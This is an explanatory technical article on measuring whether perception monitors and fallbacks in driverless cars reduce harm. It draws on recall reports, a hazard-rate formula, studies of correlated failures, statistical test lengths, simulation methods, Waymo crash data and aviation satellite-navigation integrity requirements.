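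Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes how such braking happened. When a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind, the software could mispredict its path, lose sensor precision at such close range, or brake for a supposed danger ahead. Cruise told the regulator that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. Even if that is true, a monitor that causes more needless stops increases the risk.

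Zoox, another driverless-car company, has had similar problems. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by Zoox vehicles. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox acknowledged in its recall that its software may have wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard.

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking produce many more reports, but these are harder to interpret. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints about unneeded braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord models, and lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. Carrier Management (2024) reports that about 3 million vehicles are under investigation. Dividing crashes by vehicles would not give a reliable estimate of risk, because owners' complaints do not establish that the braking was needless or that it caused the crash, and many incidents may go unreported.

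An evaluator also needs to count the benefits of acting on alarms. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed postponing stricter braking requirements and asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. In the same announcement, the agency's head credited existing systems with preventing "countless crashes". The evaluator needs figures for both the crashes prevented and the harm caused by false activations, from the same vehicles on the same roads.

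A fallback can also do harm after the vehicle has correctly recognised that something is wrong. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its car braked hard but still struck her, then stopped. The software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. It was designed to respond to many collisions by pulling over out of traffic, so the car moved off again with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, NBC Bay Area reported.

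The car should have stayed still, and Cruise's later software update would have kept it stationary. A test that scored only whether the car detected the collision would have counted this case as a success. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the defect would hardly change the average harm per mile for the example vehicle, which has a hazardous failure every 30,000 miles, and random test drives would almost never reveal it. Evaluators therefore have to list the situations in which each fallback is dangerous and simulate them, including a person under the car when the fallback is to pull over.

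## Estimate the hazard rate that remains

An evaluator can now combine the measurements into one figure, the remaining hazard rate. This is the number of harmful events per hour with the monitor and fallback in use, including events that the fallback causes:

$$\text{remaining hazard rate} = \lambda\,(1 - r\,u\,g) + F h$$

As in the break-even formula, $\lambda$ is the number of hazardous failures per hour and $F$ is the number of false alarms per hour. The share of failures prevented is now the product of three measured shares, $r$, $u$ and $g$. Of the hazardous failures, $r$ is the share that set off an alarm. Of those alarms, $u$ is the share that come before the action deadline, and $g$ is the share of these timely alarms after which the fallback prevents the harm. Finally, $h$ is the chance that a false alarm causes equally serious harm.

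Each of the three shares covers only the cases left from the previous step, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. If testers measured $g$ over all alarms, including late ones, the formula would count the late alarms against the vehicle twice.

The example vehicle has one hazardous failure per 1,000 hours, and its monitor raises an alarm on 90% of them. With hard braking, 75 of every 90 alarms came in time. Suppose the operator switches to a gentler stop, at about 4 m/s² instead of 6, to reduce the danger from behind. The vehicle then needs about 0.6 seconds more warning at 30 mph, and only 63 of the 90 alarms come in time, so $u$ is 0.7. Suppose also that closed-loop tests put fallback success at 0.95, and that one false alarm in 10,000 causes equally serious harm. Per 1,000 hours, the vehicle then has

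- $1 - 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.40$ hazardous failures that still do harm;
- $6{,}000 \times 1/10{,}000 = 0.60$ harmful events from its 6 false alarms an hour.

The total is 1.00, the same as without a monitor. The monitor and its fallback prevent 60% of hazardous failures and add no safety.

The next table changes one thing at a time to find out which improvement helps most.

| Change | Failures that do harm | Harm from false alarms | Total per 1,000 hours |
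|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| The fallback always works | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Every hazardous failure sets off an alarm | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Half as many perception failures | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Six flagged frames in a row required | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Every alarm on a failure comes in time | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Half as many false alarms | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

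Halving the false alarms lowers the total hazard rate more than raising any one of the three shares to 100%. The six-frame filter lowers recall to 78%, and its delay is assumed to lower the share of alarms in time to 60%, but the vehicle is still safer with the filter because it has only 2 false alarms an hour. Halving the perception failures also lowers the total, but that vehicle would be safer still if it ignored the monitor's alarms, because its total would then be 0.50.

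Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derive a risk formula with the same two parts for aircraft monitors. They also give an example of the harm a false alarm can do. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. Monitoring software on their Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as impossible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The roll rates were real, but the alarm triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while.

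The software worked as specified, but its false alarm came at an especially bad moment. A perception monitor may also raise most of its false alarms in unusual scenes, where a sudden stop can be more dangerous than on an ordinary road. The evaluator should therefore estimate $h$ from the situations where the false alarms occur.

### Failures that perception and monitor share

The recall in the formula must be the monitor's recall on the failures that occur in operation. This can be much lower than the monitor's average performance, because a scene that causes the perception system to fail may cause the monitor to fail too. The two may use the same camera or have been trained on data with few night scenes.

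Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse this problem for checkers, software components that look for errors in another component's output. They show that a checker's coverage, its recall on the other component's failures, cannot even be defined without specifying which component it checks. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that perception fails in situation $x$, and $C(x)$ the probability that the monitor catches the failure there. Averaged over the situations the vehicle meets, the probability of a missed failure is

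$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]\,\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}[C]\bigr) - \operatorname{Cov}(\theta, C)$$

The covariance is negative if the monitor is weakest where perception fails most, and subtracting a negative number increases the probability of a miss. Suppose a vehicle drives in two conditions:

| Condition | Share of driving hours | Hazardous failures per 1,000 hours | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.4 | 95% |
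| Heavy rain at night | 10% | 6.4 | 45% |

The monitor's recall averages 90% over driving hours, and the vehicle has one hazardous failure per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the 10% miss rate by the failure rate suggests that the monitor misses 0.10 failures per 1,000 hours. But 64% of the failures happen in heavy rain at night, where its recall is lower, so it catches only 63% of all failures and misses 0.37 per 1,000 hours. The covariance accounts for the difference of 0.27. At 63% recall, the monitor would make the example vehicle more dangerous, raising its total hazard rate from 1.00 to 1.18 per 1,000 hours.

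Littlewood and Rushby describe a way to avoid estimating this dependence. If a monitor is simple enough, engineers may be able to prove it correct, with only a small probability that the proof or its assumptions are wrong. Multiplying the main system's failure rate by that probability gives an upper limit on the rate of missed failures, apart from failures of shared parts such as sensors, which need a separate term. The method does not help with a monitor known to miss 10% of failures, because the probability that it is imperfect is 1, so the upper limit is no lower than the failure rate without a monitor.

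Artificial faults do not remove the dependence either, unless they occur in the same mix as natural ones. Popov and Strigini contrast software design faults with faults caused by cosmic radiation. Engineers can test how well a computer copes with cosmic radiation by exposing it to a stronger dose, which makes faults more frequent without changing their nature. They have no equivalent test for design faults, so the coverage measured with invented faults could in principle be far from the real value. Perception failures resemble design faults in this respect.

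### How a better driver can weaken its monitor

A monitor's recall can also fall when engineers improve the system it monitors. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, using the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive and saved it at five stages of training. The same monitor was used throughout. It tracked objects ahead with lidar and braked if the car came too close to one.

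Each version of the network first drove without the monitor through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same driving commands with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. This exposed the monitor to every hazard the network had created and prevented earlier false alarms from changing the drive.

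The network's third and fourth versions were less safe than the second, so the table compares the second with the fifth.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Standard | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

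With twice as many vehicles on the road, the extra training reduced the network's own crashes by 26% but increased the complete car's crashes by 18%. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. Assuming constant coverage would have given a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version, averaged over all traffic levels, which is 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

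The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how often. Terrosi and colleagues used a single training run and a car that crashed every few kilometres, and they did not simulate crashes caused by the monitor. They do not claim that their numbers apply to real vehicles.

The example vehicle shows why the effect is plausible. The monitor and fallback prevent 60 of every 100 hazardous failures. Suppose a software update eliminates 50 of those 60 and none of the other 40. The perception system now has half as many hazardous failures, but the monitor and fallback prevent only 10 of the remaining 50, or 20%. The rate of harmful failures stays at 0.40 per 1,000 hours, but an evaluator who still assumed 60% prevention would report 0.20.

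Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the learned component and its monitor need a joint assessment at every change to the learned component. For a vehicle, these changes call for a new estimate:

- retraining the perception system, even if its average accuracy improves;
- a new planner, top speed or fallback;
- a new sensor, monitor or threshold;
- a new city, road type or season.

The evaluator can reuse earlier work when the network is updated. Popov and Strigini point out that an update that fixes some cases and breaks none cannot increase missed failures. The evaluator can run the old and new versions on the same recordings, list the cases that only the new version gets wrong, and check whether the monitor catches them. An empty list is reassuring but covers only the recorded cases. If the monitor reads the network's internal values, false alarms need a separate check.

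### How many hours it takes to show a low rate

Suppose the operator eliminates the harm from false alarms and wants to show by driving that fewer than 0.4 harmful events per 1,000 hours remain. If events occur independently at a constant rate $\rho$ per hour, their number in $n$ hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\rho n}$. The 95% upper limit after a drive without events is the rate at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

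$$e^{-\rho n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Getting this limit down to 0.4 per 1,000 hours takes 7,500 hours without a harmful event, or 225,000 miles at 30 mph. A vehicle with a true rate of 0.4 would average three harmful events in that time, and would pass the test by having none only 5% of the time. Even a vehicle with half that rate would pass only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a vehicle would need a rate of about 0.03, which is 13 times lower than 0.4.

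A longer test can allow some events. The upper limit $\mu$ on the expected number, after $k$ events, is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

| Harmful events allowed | Upper limit on the expected number | Hours needed to show a rate below 0.4 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 11,900 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 19,400 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 42,400 |

A vehicle with half the permitted hazard rate would pass the longest of these tests about 76% of the time. The team needs to choose the test length in advance, because if it keeps extending the test after each event until the vehicle passes, it will pass unsafe vehicles more than 5% of the time.

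The same distribution gives a confidence interval for a measured rate. With three events in 7,500 hours, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.8, or 0.08 to 1.2 per 1,000 hours. The interval is too narrow if events share a cause, such as a software fault that affects the whole fleet on one foggy morning.

Stricter targets soon become impractical to verify by driving alone. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* gives a target of less than one accident per 100,000 hours to match an average German driver. Verifying this way that a system meets the target would take 300,000 hours without an accident, or 34 years of non-stop driving by one vehicle.

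The alternative is to measure each part of the formula separately and combine the results. If the monitor and fallback prevent harm in 60 of 100 hazardous failures tested, the 95% interval for the share prevented is about 50% to 70%. If the rate of hazardous failures is known to be 1 per 1,000 hours, the rate of failures that do harm is then between 0.30 and 0.50 per 1,000 hours.

The harm per false alarm is harder to estimate. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 harmless false alarms, or 5,000 hours of driving for the example vehicle. After only 3,000 harmless false alarms, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, which would allow 6 harmful events per 1,000 hours instead of the assumed 0.60. A team that has spent all its effort on recall may therefore know very little about the total hazard rate.

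### Simulate rare events efficiently

Simulation can supply more hours, but most random drives contain nothing of interest. If one drive in 100,000 ends in harm, estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 10 million random drives, though two methods need far fewer.

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and gives results from those conditions a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose low sun blinds the camera in one real drive in 1,000, and testers include it in half of their 10,000 simulated drives. Each collision in low sun then gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If 100 of the low-sun drives end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a collision per drive is $100 \times 0.002/10{,}000$, or 1 in 50,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced about ten drives with low sun and probably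 no collisions.

Splitting divides the path to a collision into stages. Testers save the simulator's state whenever the vehicle comes within, say, 10 metres of a pedestrian it has not detected, and restart the simulation from there many times with different random events. They do the same at 3 metres. If 1% of drives reach the first stage, 5% of the restarts from there reach the second, and 2% of the restarts from the second end in a collision, the probability of a collision per drive is $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.02$, or 1 in 100,000.

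Both methods reduce computing time but do not correct errors in the simulator. If low sun is five times as common as the testers assumed, the estimate from importance sampling is too low by a factor of five. Neither estimate includes types of failure that the simulator cannot produce.

Simulation can also show how well a component must perform to meet a safety limit. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, do this for a camera system that helps aircraft avoid each other. They vary the system's field of view and how well it detects aircraft at different distances, then look for the combinations that keep near-collisions below a limit. Testing every combination with 10,000 encounters would take about 35 million simulations. Their method instead simulates one encounter at a time, uses each result to update the estimates for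 similar combinations, and chooses the next combination based on those estimates.

An evaluator could search in the same way for combinations of recall, delay and false-alarm rate that keep the remaining hazard rate low enough. Katz and colleagues used limits of 10% and 30% for the probability of failure, so for very rare events the evaluator would need to combine their search with one of the two methods above.

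### Run the monitor silently on the road

In silent running, the monitor scores every frame on real roads and the vehicle's computer stores the alarms without triggering the fallback. This measures the false-alarm rate safely. At 6 false alarms an hour, 100 hours of driving produce about 600, enough to estimate the rate to within about 8% if the alarms are independent.

Measuring recall takes far longer. At one hazardous failure per 1,000 hours, collecting 100 failures takes 100,000 hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving eight hours a day, would need 125 days.

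Staff also have to find failures without relying on the monitor. If they review only the clips that the monitor flagged, they will find only failures it caught, and its recall will appear to be 100%. Better sources are safety-driver takeovers and object lists that a slower, more accurate system computes afterwards using later frames. If the monitor flagged 45 of 50 failures that led to takeovers, its estimated recall is 90%. This estimate may still be too high, because drivers and monitors may detect the same obvious failures and miss the same subtle ones.

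Silent running, like a recording, cannot measure how well the fallback works or how dangerous a needless stop is. However, the evaluator can recreate the takeovers in a simulator and let the fallback act there.

### Why fleet crash rates do not isolate the monitor

Crash statistics from a large fleet measure real harm, but only for the vehicle as a whole. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in US cities without a human driver through June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

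There were about three crashes with serious injuries instead of the expected 58, a 95% reduction. The 95% confidence interval for three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so chance cannot explain the difference. This is strong evidence that Waymo's complete system is safer than human drivers on these roads.

The reduction is relative to human drivers, not to the same cars without a monitor, so it is not evidence about any particular monitor. Better sensors, cautious planning and careful choice of routes could all contribute to it. The fleet's record would look excellent even if one of its monitors did slightly more harm than good.

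Splitting the crashes by type does not solve the problem. Waymo reports 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle rear-ended another, 48% fewer than the expected 169. The reduction for crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96%. Needless braking would add to the rear-end crashes, but so would drivers who fail to stop behind a car waiting at a red light.

For a fair comparison, the operator would first install the monitor in a randomly chosen half of the fleet and keep everything else identical. If the monitor reduced harmful events from 1.0 to 0.4 per 1,000 hours, the operator would need about 30,000 hours in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Waymo's much lower injury-crash rate, each half would have to drive about 2 billion miles to detect a monitor that prevents 10% of these crashes, which is more than seven times the total distance in Waymo's report. The evaluator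 is therefore unlikely to detect one monitor's effect on a safe fleet from crash rates and has to rely on the separate measurements.

### Satellite navigation as a model for requirements

Aviation already sets requirements that cover missed alerts, timing and interruptions together. An aircraft approaching a runway in cloud may depend on a position calculated from satellite signals, and a faulty signal can shift that position without any visible sign. Systems such as Europe's EGNOS use ground stations to check the signals, and broadcast corrections and warnings.

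The European Space Agency (ESA) lists the requirements for a Category I approach, a common type of precision landing. *Performance measurement of EGNOS integrity and continuity*, an article in the trade magazine *Coordinates*, adds the continuity figure set by ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation.

| Requirement | Value | Counterpart for a perception monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 15 m vertically | The error that counts as a hazardous failure |
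| Time to alert | 6 seconds | The time available for detection |
| Integrity risk | 2 in 10 million per approach | Hazardous failures without a timely alarm |
| Continuity risk | 8 in a million per 15 seconds | Interruptions, including false alarms |

The *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report*, by ARAIM TSG, a group of European and US experts, also requires the system to warn the pilot within six seconds on comparable approaches. According to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, EGNOS has 5.2 seconds to detect the problem and deliver the warning, and the onboard equipment has 0.8 seconds to display it.

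Integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds the alert limit and no warning arrives in time, so it depends on the failure rate as well as the monitor. If signals became dangerously wrong in one approach in 10,000, the monitor could miss or delay the warning in at most one such case in 500 to meet the requirement. A more reliable signal would allow a less sensitive monitor. CAAP (2020), the Philippine aviation authority, states the requirement for the combination of satellite-navigation elements and a fault-free receiver, so receiver faults need a separate allowance.

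The continuity requirement prevents a provider from achieving high integrity by raising alarms all the time. An approach lasts about 150 seconds, so the permitted risk of an interruption is about 1 in 12,500 approaches, which is 400 times the permitted integrity risk. EGNOS does not fully meet this requirement. ESA gives EGNOS's continuity risk as less than 1 in 10,000 per 15 seconds in the core of its service area, a limit about 12 times looser than ICAO's. The European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) confirms that EGNOS has waivers for continuity, so aviation authorities have accepted more interruptions without permitting more missed alerts.

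That choice makes sense when a pilot can safely break off an approach. A car that stops in fast traffic has no such safe option, so its false-alarm limit needs to take account of the danger of stopping. For the example vehicle, a combined requirement could be:

- at most 0.2 hazardous failures per 1,000 hours without an alarm before the action deadline;
- at most one false alarm an hour;
- a fallback that prevents the harm after at least 95% of timely alarms;
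- at most one false alarm in 10,000 that causes equally serious harm.

With one hazardous failure per 1,000 hours, a vehicle that exactly met all four limits would have 0.24 harmful events per 1,000 hours from failures and 0.10 from false alarms. The total of 0.34 is about a third of the rate without a monitor.

Aviation's fixed time to alert does not suit the vehicle, because the vehicle's deadline changes with speed, distance and braking. Such requirements would also be hard to verify. Demonstrating an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million from approaches alone would take 15 million approaches without a missed alert, and Coordinates calls this risk very difficult to quantify. Navigation engineers can divide the permitted risk among known causes, as in the fault tree that ESA describes, but perception engineers have no comparably complete list of the ways a neural network's perception can fail.
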